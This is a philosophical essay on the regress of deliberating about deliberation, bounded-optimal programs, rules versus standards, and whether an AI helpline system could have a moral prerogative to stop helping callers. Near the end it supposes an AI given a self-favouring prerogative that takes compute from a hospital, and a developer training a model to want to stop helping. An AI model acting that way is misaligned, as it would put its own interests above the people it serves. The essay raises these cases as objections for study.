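Either the helpline or its designers must set the limit of 10 deliberations in every 100 calls. If the helpline sets it, it uses compute that could have gone to callers, and it first has to decide how much compute to use on setting the limit, which takes compute too. Bales's critics used a similar regress against act consequentialism, but the regress is a problem for any view that counts the resources used in deliberation.

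Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Under the standard theory of rational choice, they should calculate the digit, even if that would cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether this would lead to paradox. Philosophers have not agreed on what the paradox would be. Holly Smith's *Deciding How to Decide* (1991), for example, is subtitled "Is There a Regress Problem?"

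### Why each further question matters less

In the earlier example, assessing Ben improved the choice between him and Ana by 0.1 on average. Suppose an assessment costs 0.04, for a net gain of 0.06. Suppose also that only half of all pairs of callers are like Ana and Ben. In the other half, no assessment could change the choice, so the 0.04 is wasted. A system that always assesses gains an average of 0.01 per pair. If it first worked out which kind of pair it had, and assessed only those like Ana and Ben, it would gain an average of 0.03, minus the cost of working that out. This extra step is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.02 per pair.

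If asking this question costs 0.01 and always gives the right answer, then the system can save at most 0.01 by first asking whether the question is worth asking for this particular pair. Each further question can save at most the cost of the one below it, so it is worth asking only if it costs less than that one. There is no reason to expect that it will, because questions about how to think are often harder than questions about Ben. Thorstad makes the same point more generally, arguing that costs rise quickly with each level while benefits soon shrink.

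So a system that kept deliberating about its deliberation would be making a mistake. But the example gives the system all the costs and gains without any computation, and a real system would have to estimate them.

### Habits that stop the regress

Railton thinks people can develop standing dispositions to give a decision more or less time, depending on how important it looks, how much information they have and how predictable their choice is. He thinks it is often best to rely on these dispositions rather than calculate how long to think, for example when deciding which shoelace to tie first.

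This explains how people manage to act at all, but not whether they stopped deliberating at the right point. A disposition that relies on how important a case looks will fail a caller who asks only whether a headache can wait until Monday, if the headache is the start of something serious. By Railton's standard, it may still be the best disposition available, and someone can have the best one without ever checking that it is. Children pick up most of their dispositions from other people and their own mistakes, but an AI system gets them from training, which gives a developer a chance to choose them.

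Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the problem to be explaining why it is rational to stop deliberating, since people plainly do stop in daily life. Lin's answer is roughly that stopping is justified once further deliberation about how to deliberate is no longer obviously better than acting. In the example above, a question that uses as much compute as it could possibly save doesn't meet this test, so the system may act without proving that it has thought for exactly the right time. But it has to recognize this without calculating whether more thought is obviously better, because that calculation would put it back in the regress. Lin's condition therefore seems to need something like Railton's dispositions to work in practice.

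The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that people should, at some level, stop deliberating and take an option that is good enough. Thorstad doesn't see how this helps, because someone still has to decide what counts as good enough, in what order to look at the options and when to lower the standard. For example, if a helpline takes the first caller whose need is above 0.6, someone has to choose that threshold.

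### Describing the whole regress at once

Lipman approaches the regress as an economist who wants to predict what someone will do. In one example, a person sees a 500-digit number but doesn't know whether it is prime. They can take either $100 or a payment that is $200 if the number isn't prime and nothing if it is. They could guess, try to compute the answer, buy a book of algorithms or learn a new programming language, and they may be unsure how well any of these would work. A full description of their situation has to include all these options, their uncertainty about each one, and whatever they could do to reduce that uncertainty.

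Let U(O) be a person's uncertainty about a set of options O, and let D(U(O)) be the options they have once every way of resolving that uncertainty is included. Lipman looks for a set that satisfies

O = D(U(O)).

Such a set already contains every way of thinking about the options in it, so there is no higher level to add. Adding levels one at a time doesn't always reach such a set, even with infinitely many levels. Lipman proved that a longer kind of sequence, called transfinite, always does. The ordinary infinite sequence is enough if thoughts use finitely many symbols, the number of steps has a limit, and no single computation draws on infinitely many levels. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a cap on its tokens comes close to meeting these conditions.

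Lipman then argues that the person must choose whichever option in the set seems best to them, since nothing else could explain their choice. The person doesn't have to work through the sequence, because only the researcher modelling them does that.

The proof settles economists' doubts about whether they could consistently describe people as bad at choosing acts but good at choosing methods. It is less useful to someone building a helpline, because it shows that a suitable set of options exists without showing how to construct it. It also takes the agent's impressions as given, however mistaken they are. A system that greatly overrated its own reasoning would reason for far too long and still be choosing optimally in Lipman's sense. Lipman also notes that some uncertainty always remains, because no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

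Thorstad doubts that agents with limited powers ever face problems like the one at the end of Lipman's sequence. Thorstad judges acts and ways of deciding separately, so each level has its own best answer. Agents face only the levels at which they can do something, which for people may be the first few. At the twelfth level, it may be best to do nothing, because any deliberation there would take too much effort and be too unreliable. We can be sure that each level has a solution without solving them all together.

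This seems right, and it avoids the conclusion that no act could ever be rational. But it doesn't explain how an agent finds the best answer at the highest level it can reach, where it has no further deliberation to guide it. Thorstad points to the view that people rely largely on feelings there, such as a sense that an answer may be wrong. An AI system needs a substitute for these feelings, and its designers are the obvious people to provide one.

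### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, base their definition of rationality on this division of labour. They reject several older ideals. A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the best expected result at that moment, but choosing takes time, so no such agent can exist in a complicated setting. A program can eventually find what would have been the best choice, but in chess this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A program that found the ideal amount of thought for every decision would run into the regress, because finding that amount is often harder than making the decision.

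They propose to judge whole programs instead of single acts or single stretches of reasoning, because "it is over programs that designers have control." A program is bounded-optimal if it does at least as well as any other program that the same machine could run in the same setting. In symbols, it is the program *l* that maximizes

V(*l*, M, E),

where M is the machine, E is the environment it works in, and V is the value of what happens when the program runs. Thinking needs no separate price in this formula. If a program thinks for too long, it helps fewer people and its V is lower.

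The system with 100 units of compute does 64.2 units of good if it uses 0.1 units to assess each caller and applies a fixed cut-off of 0.64. A second program recalculates the best cut-off for each caller, using another 0.05 units each time. Even with the best cut-off for its higher compute use, it does only 58.2 units of good, less than the first program, which never checks whether its cut-off is right.

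Russell and Subramanian show how to find bounded-optimal programs for some simple machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as an example. Because exact optimality is hard to achieve, they also define a weaker standard. Roughly, a program meets it if, on complex enough tasks, a machine faster by some fixed factor would let it match the best program on the original machine.

They compare their approach to the shift in moral philosophy from judging individual acts to judging general policies. They say philosophers made that shift because what is rational for individuals can conflict with what is rational for society, not because right acts are hard to compute. Limited compute is a separate reason to evaluate policies, and act consequentialists can accept it because writing a program is itself an act with consequences.

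So has the regress ended? The machine no longer has to deal with it, but the designers have to search for a good program, and they must decide how long to search. They are in a much better position than the machine, though. Like the people who choose Hare's principles, they can work while no caller is waiting and spread the cost over every later case. They can also run two programs on last month's calls and keep the better one without understanding why it is better. (Russell and Subramanian agree with Daniel Dennett, who discussed how a philosophy department might choose its PhD students, that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.)

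Designers search for a good program until they have an ordinary reason to stop, such as a deadline or the end of a budget. This is much like Railton's answer, applied to designers. If they stop too early, they may miss a better program, but the machine still doesn't have to compute how long to deliberate.

### What a rule costs to make

Lawmakers face a similar choice about when to do the thinking. They can ban driving above 55 miles an hour, which is a rule because they settle its meaning before anybody drives, or they can ban driving at an excessive speed, which is a standard because a court decides afterwards what counts as excessive. Kaplow (1992) analyses this choice in economic terms in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules usually take more work to create, but standards take more work to use because drivers and courts have to fill in what the lawmakers left open. The more often a law will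 apply, the more sense it makes to work out its meaning once, in advance.

Kaplow distinguishes when this work is done from how simple or complex a law is. People often complain that rules cover cases they shouldn't and miss cases they should cover, but this may be a complaint about short rules. "Answer anyone who mentions chest pain first" misses many heart attacks because it names one symptom. A rule that named 40 symptoms would miss fewer, and its designers would still write it before any calls came in.

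In *Second-Order Decisions*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2023) applies the same idea to daily life and institutions. He argues that people and organizations should try to minimize the sum of the resources they use in deciding and the losses from their errors, although he warns that the two have no simple common measure. A helpline could combine deliberation in advance and on the spot in four ways.

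| | Little thought during the call | Much thought during the call |
|---|---|---|
| Little thought in advance | Draw lots among callers | Leave each case to the model or to a nurse |
| Much thought in advance | Apply a tested priority rule | Write a detailed code and still reason at length about every call |

Sunstein thinks firm rules suit agents who face many similar decisions and need to plan, as most helplines do. Delegating makes sense when someone else has the time and expertise to decide better. A model that passes its hardest cases to a nurse saves its own compute, but the nurse's time may be scarcer. Sunstein expects heavy thought both before and during a decision to rarely be worthwhile, except when the issue is extremely important, such as whether to start a war.

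The rule from the discussion of overrides can show how the costs add up. That rule failed in 2% of cases and lost 100 units each time, or 2 units per case on average, while deliberating about every case cost 5. Suppose it takes 1,000,000 units to make the rule, including the research, the testing and the training. Each use of the rule saves 5 units of deliberation and loses 2 through errors, for a net gain of 3. The rule therefore pays for itself after

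1,000,000 / (5 − 2) ≈ 333,000 uses.

A service with ten million cases a day reaches that number in 48 minutes. A local service with 200 cases a day takes about four and a half years, so it would probably do better to borrow somebody else's rule or let the system deliberate.

Designers can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop improving a rule. If another 1,000,000 units of work would cut the average loss from 2 units to 1.5, the total reduction in loss equals the extra work after two million further uses. The large service should do this work right away, and the small one should never do it. This calculation also measures the value of computation, but it counts the benefit over all the cases the rule will govern.

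### One mistake in every copy

A rule shared by millions of conversations also spreads its designers' mistakes to all of them. If 1,000 human dispatchers each use their own judgement, and each has a one in ten chance of adopting a bad way of setting priorities, about 100 of them will adopt one. If all 1,000 follow a single rule that has a one in ten chance of being bad, usually none of them will go wrong, but sometimes all of them will. The expected number is the same, but the harm may be greater with a single rule because errors in the same direction can add up. If every copy of a system sends people with the same mild symptom to hospital, the hospitals could run out of beds for other patients.

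This is a weaker argument for case-by-case deliberation than it seems, because copies of the same model also share their biases when they reason. Using different models, or trying different rules in different places, would reduce the risk of shared mistakes. A mistake in a written rule may also be easier to fix, since an operator can change one sentence and update every copy, while a fault in the model's reasoning may require retraining.

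The designers can also test the rule before they rely on it. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that it loses 2 units per case, as intended, and a 10% chance that it loses 10. Its expected loss is 2.8 units, below the deliberation cost of 5, so they ought to adopt it if they can't learn more. If a trial would show which loss is correct, they could drop the rule if it loses 10 and deliberate instead, which would raise their expected saving from 2.2 units per case to 2.7. Over ten million cases, the trial is worth up to five million units, five times what it took to make the rule.

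Sunstein recommends small, reversible steps to people who lack reliable information and have reason to fear unexpected harm. An operator could start by using a new rule for 1% of callers. The trial has to last long enough to include different conditions, because a rule that works in June may fail during a winter flu outbreak.

Circumstances can also change after a successful trial. If a new illness spreads and the rule begins to fail in 8% of cases, it loses 8 units per case, 3 more than deliberating would. At ten million cases a day, keeping the rule loses an extra 30 million units a day, 30 times what it took to make the rule. Large services therefore gain the most from making rules, but they also lose the most if they don't revise them. At a small service, callers' needs may change before the rule has saved as much as it took to make.

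Bounded optimality has the same weakness. A program is optimal for a particular environment, so one optimized for last year's callers may be wrong for this year's. The designers could have the system monitor for signs of change, such as a sudden rise in calls about one symptom, and report them. The system would then do a little deliberating on behalf of its designers, who would decide whether to replace the rule in every copy.

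### What developers publish about rules and judgement

The large AI developers now publish documents that describe how they want their models to decide. Anthropic's constitution for Claude generally favours judgement over strict rules. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate, but says that they fail to anticipate every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. It also says that training a model on a narrow rule may change its behaviour elsewhere, a concern with no close parallel in law. A model that learns to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

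Anthropic's constitution contains a short list of absolute prohibitions on the most dangerous acts, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic accepts that these may give the wrong answer in rare cases and thinks the reliability is worth it. It also notes that every copy of a model has the same weights, so the copies share errors, which compound.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, in October 2026. The new version rests on five values, with faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation. It drops much of the earlier detailed guidance on style but keeps firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. OpenAI argues that as models become more capable, they need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover.

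Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, relies more on rules. It puts human control ahead of capability and getting a task done. A model that can't finish a task within the rules must let the task fail, even if it finds a way around them. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

The developers' stated reasons concern safety, predictability, human control and the ability to handle new situations. None of them is that deliberation uses compute needed to help someone else. Anthropic comes closest when it says that firm commitments save a model from rearguing its ethics whenever somebody presents a clever case against them, but its concern there is manipulation. These documents mainly address how a model should treat the person it is talking to, and a developer who sells tokens can usually buy more chips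 when demand grows. Limited compute gives an operator with a fixed budget and a queue of callers a reason for rules that the developers had less need to consider.

A developer can also prefer judgement without requiring long deliberation. A trained model can apply its judgement in a few tokens because the developer has put in most of the effort beforehand, as someone who writes a rule does.

Few studies have tested the two approaches directly. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained models with feedback based on written principles, comparing detailed lists with a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models learned a good deal from the single principle and expressed no interest in goals such as gaining power, but the detailed lists still gave better control over specific kinds of harm. Anthropic later found that explaining why some actions are better was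 more effective than giving examples of good behaviour. This also favours teaching reasons, although examples are not the same as rules.

Neither study set out to measure how much good a model does with a fixed amount of compute. To test that, a developer could train one copy of a model to apply a priority rule and another on the reasons behind the rule, then give both the same queue of callers and the same number of tokens. The mix of callers should change halfway through, because a model that understands the rule's purpose might adapt to the change. Until then, the copy that learned only the rule might save more compute.

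## Do helping rules work as moral prerogatives?

An AI system that runs a helpline needs a rule for when it may stop helping, as well as a rule for whom to answer first. Suppose the operator limits it to 100 people a day. The system then turns away the 101st caller, even though it could have helped. A volunteer who goes home after a long shift also leaves callers without help, and most people think the volunteer may do so. Whether the system has the same kind of permission depends on why the volunteer may leave.

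### How much weight people may give themselves

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposes that people may give their own interests extra weight when they decide how much to do for others. He calls this permission an agent-centred prerogative. If M is the extra weight, someone may choose an act over an alternative with a better outcome only when

loss to others ≤ M × what the better alternative would cost the agent.

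This has to hold for every better alternative. Suppose M is 10, and Rosa, who volunteers at a helpline, would lose 3 units of well-being if she stayed another hour and missed her daughter's birthday dinner. She may leave if callers would lose no more than 30 units as a result, but must stay if they would lose more. Under act consequentialism, she would have to stay whenever callers would lose more than 3.

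Scheffler doesn't give M a value and says the precision is artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that M might grow with the sacrifice. Someone might have to accept a headache if others would gain five times as much as they lose, but have to give up their legs only if others would gain twenty or thirty times as much.

Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, shows why the formula has to cover every better alternative. Suppose a donor can give all her money, which produces an outcome worth 100 and leaves her 10 worse off. If she gives most of it, the outcome is worth 99 and she is 1 worse off. If she gives nothing, the outcome is worth 50. Let M be 6. Compared only with giving everything, giving nothing seems permissible, because the outcome is worse by 50, just five times the 10 she would sacrifice. But compared with giving most of her money, giving nothing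 makes the outcome worse by 49 to spare her a sacrifice of 1, which the formula forbids. She may stop at giving most, since giving the rest would leave her another 9 worse off and improve the outcome by only 1. Similarly, Rosa can't refuse a two-minute call on the ground that staying all night would be too much.

Rosa may also stay if she wants to, because Scheffler's view always allows people to bring about the best outcome.

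Scheffler considered a simpler arrangement, in which people must do the most good half the time and may do anything in the other half. He rejected it because it would split each person into "a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist", and would let a sadist spend the free half hurting people. A limit of 100 people a day has a similar structure, because it ignores how burdensome the next call would be and how much the caller needs help.

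### Why people may favour their own projects

Scheffler defends the prerogative on the grounds that people have their own points of view, from which they care about their own projects and relationships far more than an impartial ranking of outcomes would justify. A consequentialist can allow for this by counting the hardship of giving up a project, and then requiring whatever lets the most people carry out their plans. Scheffler thinks this leaves something out. Once the total includes Rosa's disappointment, the dinner has no further bearing on what she may do, although it matters to her much more than its weight in the total reflects. The prerogative lets her act partly from her own point of view. Scheffler claims only that this is one rational way to take account of what people are like, not that it refutes consequentialism.

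Kagan (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, doubts that Scheffler has shown even this. People usually don't promote the overall good, but that doesn't show that they needn't. If it did, the same argument would justify complete selfishness. Kagan suggests two ways to complete the argument, though he isn't sure that either would succeed. A general requirement to promote the good might lack the motivational support that a genuine moral requirement needs, or commitments and close relationships might be valuable enough for morality to protect them. Both suggestions seem to rest on facts about human beings that may not hold for a machine.

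### The rich uncle

Kagan's main objection is that the formula doesn't distinguish between harming people and failing to help them. Suppose $10,000 is worth 100 units to someone, a stranger's life is worth 1,000, and M is 10. The formula then lets them keep $10,000 that would have saved the stranger, which most people would accept. But it also seems to let them kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. A smaller M would forbid the murder, but it would also require them to spend the $10,000 to save the stranger.

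In a later essay, Scheffler replies that the two sums are not equal. The murderer also faces fear, shame and the risk of prison, so most people would be better off without the inheritance. That is true, but it would be troubling if the formula let someone kill because they felt no remorse.

Scheffler's better reply is to change the prerogative so that people may favour their own interests only if they don't harm others in doing so. He argues that people can learn and obey prohibitions on harming more easily than requirements to prevent harm, and that such prohibitions fit how people already think about responsibility. The revised version forbids killing the uncle for money and still lets people keep their savings. But Scheffler accepts that some readers will want a deeper reason for the added condition.

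### A rule to stop after 100 people

Turning away person 101 is a failure to help, so the revised prerogative could in principle cover it. Suppose that helping this person would take one unit of compute and do 0.5 units of good, and that the system has no comfort or plans of its own to lose. Its personal loss is then zero, and multiplying that by ten, or by any larger value of M, still gives zero. Scheffler's formula therefore does not let the system refuse, even though the helping rule requires it to stop.

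The operator may have a good reason for the rule. If a unit of compute would do 0.5 units of good now but 0.8 for an emergency caller overnight, stopping is better for others by 0.3. Act consequentialism would then require the system to stop, so it would need no prerogative. If nobody will need the unit overnight, stopping loses 0.5 units of good, and a prerogative based on the system's own costs cannot justify that loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar complaint about "satisficing" views, which require people to do only a reasonable amount of good. Such a view can let someone withhold a further benefit even if they could provide it by pressing a button, at no cost to themselves.

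A cap that saves compute for others also differs from Rosa's prerogative in who can set it aside. Rosa can give up her dinner because the loss is hers. If the system keeps helping people past its cap of 100, the overnight caller bears the loss. The system therefore isn't entitled to set the cap aside, just as a charity's treasurer isn't entitled to give the rent money to a beggar.

Reducing the compute needed to help each person also affects helping rules and moral prerogatives differently. If helping each person took half a unit, the operator could raise the cap from 100 to 200 and keep the same reserve. If there were enough compute to help everyone, the cap would have no purpose.

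Prerogatives also depend on how much good people can do. Mulgan imagines that Oxfam becomes ten times as effective. A donor who follows Scheffler's formula must then keep giving until the next dollar requires ten times the sacrifice it did at the old stopping point. Mulgan counts this against Scheffler because the change has nothing to do with the donor's own circumstances. If better software let Rosa help twice as many people in her extra hour, callers would lose 50 units when she left, so she would have to stay. But her evening would still count for something, however cheap compute became.

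| | Rosa's prerogative | A cap that saves compute for others |
|---|---|---|
| What justifies it? | Her own point of view and projects | The good that the saved compute can do |
| Does it track the agent's own costs? | Yes | No |
| What if compute gets cheaper? | She may have to do more, but her sacrifice still counts | The operator should raise the cap or drop it |
| May the agent waive it? | Yes | No, because others would bear the loss |
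| Is stopping ever objectively wrong? | Not if the loss to others is within the limit | It depends on the moral theory |

An act is objectively wrong if it is wrong given the facts, whatever the agent could have known.

### Excuses and permissions

Suppose the night turns out to be quiet and the reserve goes unused. Helping person 101 would then have been better, though the system could not have known this when it turned them away. If keeping the unit had the higher expected value, a metered system that judges acts by expected outcomes did the right thing. For Hare and Railton, the rule guides the system and may excuse it, but turning person 101 away was still wrong, as was Juan's trip to see Linda.

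According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two-level views let people follow less demanding rules, but those who find consequentialism too demanding want it to actually be permissible to keep something for themselves. If Rosa asks whether she may go to the dinner, it doesn't help her much to hear that going is wrong but that she should follow a rule that lets her go. The best rule might also require a great deal of her, especially if few other people were helping.

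Arneson (2004), in *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?*, answers by separating wrongness from blame. An act is wrong if it fails to produce the best consequences, but the person who does it may not deserve blame if doing better would have been exceptionally hard. On this view, Rosa may act wrongly by leaving even though no one has grounds to condemn her. This makes consequentialism easier to live with, but the original objection was about what people must do, which Arneson's answer doesn't change. People who want to avoid doing wrong get little relief from knowing they won't be blamed for it.

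In *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, Gustafsson treats wrongness as a matter of degree. How wrong an act is depends partly on how much worse its consequences are than those of the alternatives, and partly on how difficult the better alternatives are. Leaving would then be less wrong for Rosa than for a volunteer who would find it easy to stay.

Neither proposal does much to excuse the helpline's system, because person 101 is no harder to help than person 100. Its excuse has to be that it couldn't know the reserve would go unused, or that it was following the best rule available. That raises the question of whether the people who wrote the rule also have an excuse.

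Mulgan discusses a case from Derek Parfit that resembles Juan's. Clare gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. Parfit thinks she acts wrongly but isn't to blame for the act or for keeping the motives that led to it, since losing those motives would have made things worse overall.

Mulgan compares Clare with Affluent, who pays for her children's music lessons when the money would do far more good at a charity. Affluent has long known that such choices would keep coming up and could have made herself more impartial, so Clare's excuse doesn't seem to apply to her. An operator whose records show 20 unused units on most nights is more like Affluent than like Clare, because the operator could have raised the cap months ago, even though the system only followed its rule.

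Under Hooker's view, turning person 101 away is permissible, even on a quiet night, if the best code contains the cap. The effects of people accepting the code justify this permission, so its basis differs from Rosa's. Scheffler distinguishes his prerogative from permissions that other kinds of consequentialist might defend, since he argues for it on independent grounds. Hooker's aid rule limits the giver's total sacrifice, but a system that sacrifices nothing never reaches the limit.

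A rule to "help at least 100 people" leaves the system free to help more, as a prerogative would. But a cap that protects overnight callers has to be worded as "help no more than 100 people." If the best code contains that cap, the system has a duty to stop at 100 and would act wrongly by helping one more person.

### Could an AI system have a prerogative of its own?

Bernard Williams objected that utilitarianism requires people to treat the projects they have built their lives around as dispensable (Tanyi 2015, *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*). An AI system could have a prerogative on these grounds only if it had something of its own that helping could damage.

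It is hard to see what a moral prerogative would protect for a helpline's AI system. The system doesn't get tired or give up time with family. If it has a project at all, it is probably to help people, and helping person 101 would advance that project. Scheffler mentions a person whose project is simply to bring about the best outcome. His view allows them to pursue it, but they don't need the prerogative to do so.

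But nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences or interests. Models express preferences and in some tests act on them. In 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare. That permission is much closer to a prerogative than the cap, because it addresses possible harm to the model and the model doesn't have to use it.

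Even if helping causes a system real losses, they must be large enough to justify refusing. With M at 10, a system may refuse a caller who would gain 0.5 only if helping would cause the system a loss of at least 0.05. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has welfare, and that if it does, an abusive conversation would reduce its welfare by 0.2. The expected loss is 0.02, so the model may end the conversation if the caller stands to gain no more than 0.2. It could end a conversation with an abusive caller who has a trivial question, but not with one in serious danger. This calculation doesn't support stopping after 100 people.

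Perhaps a system doesn't need welfare to have a moral prerogative. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, takes Scheffler's permission to cover everything a person naturally wants, including another person's well-being, and not only self-interest. On that reading, a model's stable preferences might be enough. But a developer could exploit this by training a model to want to stop helping after 100 people. Upbringing shapes what humans want too, but parents seldom choose a child's desires in order to spend less on helping strangers.

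Other defences of prerogatives put less weight on personal costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument that people's bodies, time and resources would not really belong to them if they always had to use them for the greatest good. This argument gives little support to a prerogative for an AI system, since its compute belongs to somebody else. Scheffler also describes his prerogative as a limit on people's responsibility for producing the best outcomes. If such a limit could be justified without appeal to personal costs, even a system without welfare might not be responsible for everyone who needs help. The limit could allow a helpline that serves one county to turn away callers from the next, but it wouldn't determine when the helpline could stop answering people in its own county.

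Giving AI systems prerogatives would also bring back Kagan's objection. A system that could give its own interests ten times the weight of anyone else's, with no ban on harming, might take compute from a hospital whenever the patients lost no more than ten times what the system gained. Anyone who gave a system a prerogative would therefore need Scheffler's revised version. They would also need better evidence than anyone has now that the system has interests to weigh.

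### Could it inherit one from a user or developer?

A system might instead act on a prerogative that belongs to someone else. Suppose a novelist pays for an AI assistant. Lending its compute to strangers for a week would do them 25 units of good and do her 3 units of harm, because her book would be late. With M at 10, she may keep the assistant working on the book. It would be odd if the assistant had to give away what she is free to keep. Only she can waive her prerogative, so the assistant may not decide for her to lend the compute.

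The argument against inheritance is that prerogatives are personal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone may save their own life instead of two strangers' lives, but a third person who could save either must save the two. If the assistant is an agent in its own right, it is in the third person's position and must count the novelist's delay like any other burden. On Bennett's reading, the assistant might escape this conclusion if it cared about her in particular. The Stanford entry also allows agents to give extra weight to people close to them, but a model that serves millions of users can hardly be close to all of them.

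Whether the novelist's prerogative covers the assistant's work depends largely on whether the assistant is an agent or a means by which she acts. When it edits a chapter on her instructions, it is more like a typewriter, and her prerogative covers what it does. That comparison would fit less well if she let it decide for itself which strangers to help and how much.

A public helpline has a much weaker claim. Its money is there to help callers, so the operator gives up little of its own by spending it on them. Scheffler also suggests that people who take on obligations, such as promises, ordinarily lose the right to put their own interests ahead of the interests of the people they are obligated to. They may neglect the obligation if that would be better overall, but not merely for their own benefit. An operator that has promised to answer callers could therefore cap the service to protect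 other callers, but not for its own convenience.

A developer who pays for a free helpline out of their own savings bears real costs, so the system could act on that developer's prerogative. Scheffler's formula would still rarely produce a fixed number such as 100. If every call costs the developer the same and every caller gains the same, the ratio of gain to cost is the same for every call, so the developer may refuse everyone or no one. Mulgan proves the equivalent result for donations.

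A stopping point in between exists only if the developer loses more from each further call than from the last, as they would if the money came first from luxuries and later from the rent. With M at 10 and callers who each gain 0.5, the developer may stop once they would lose 0.05 from the next call. That might happen after 100 calls or after 10,000, depending on the developer's income and the price of compute.
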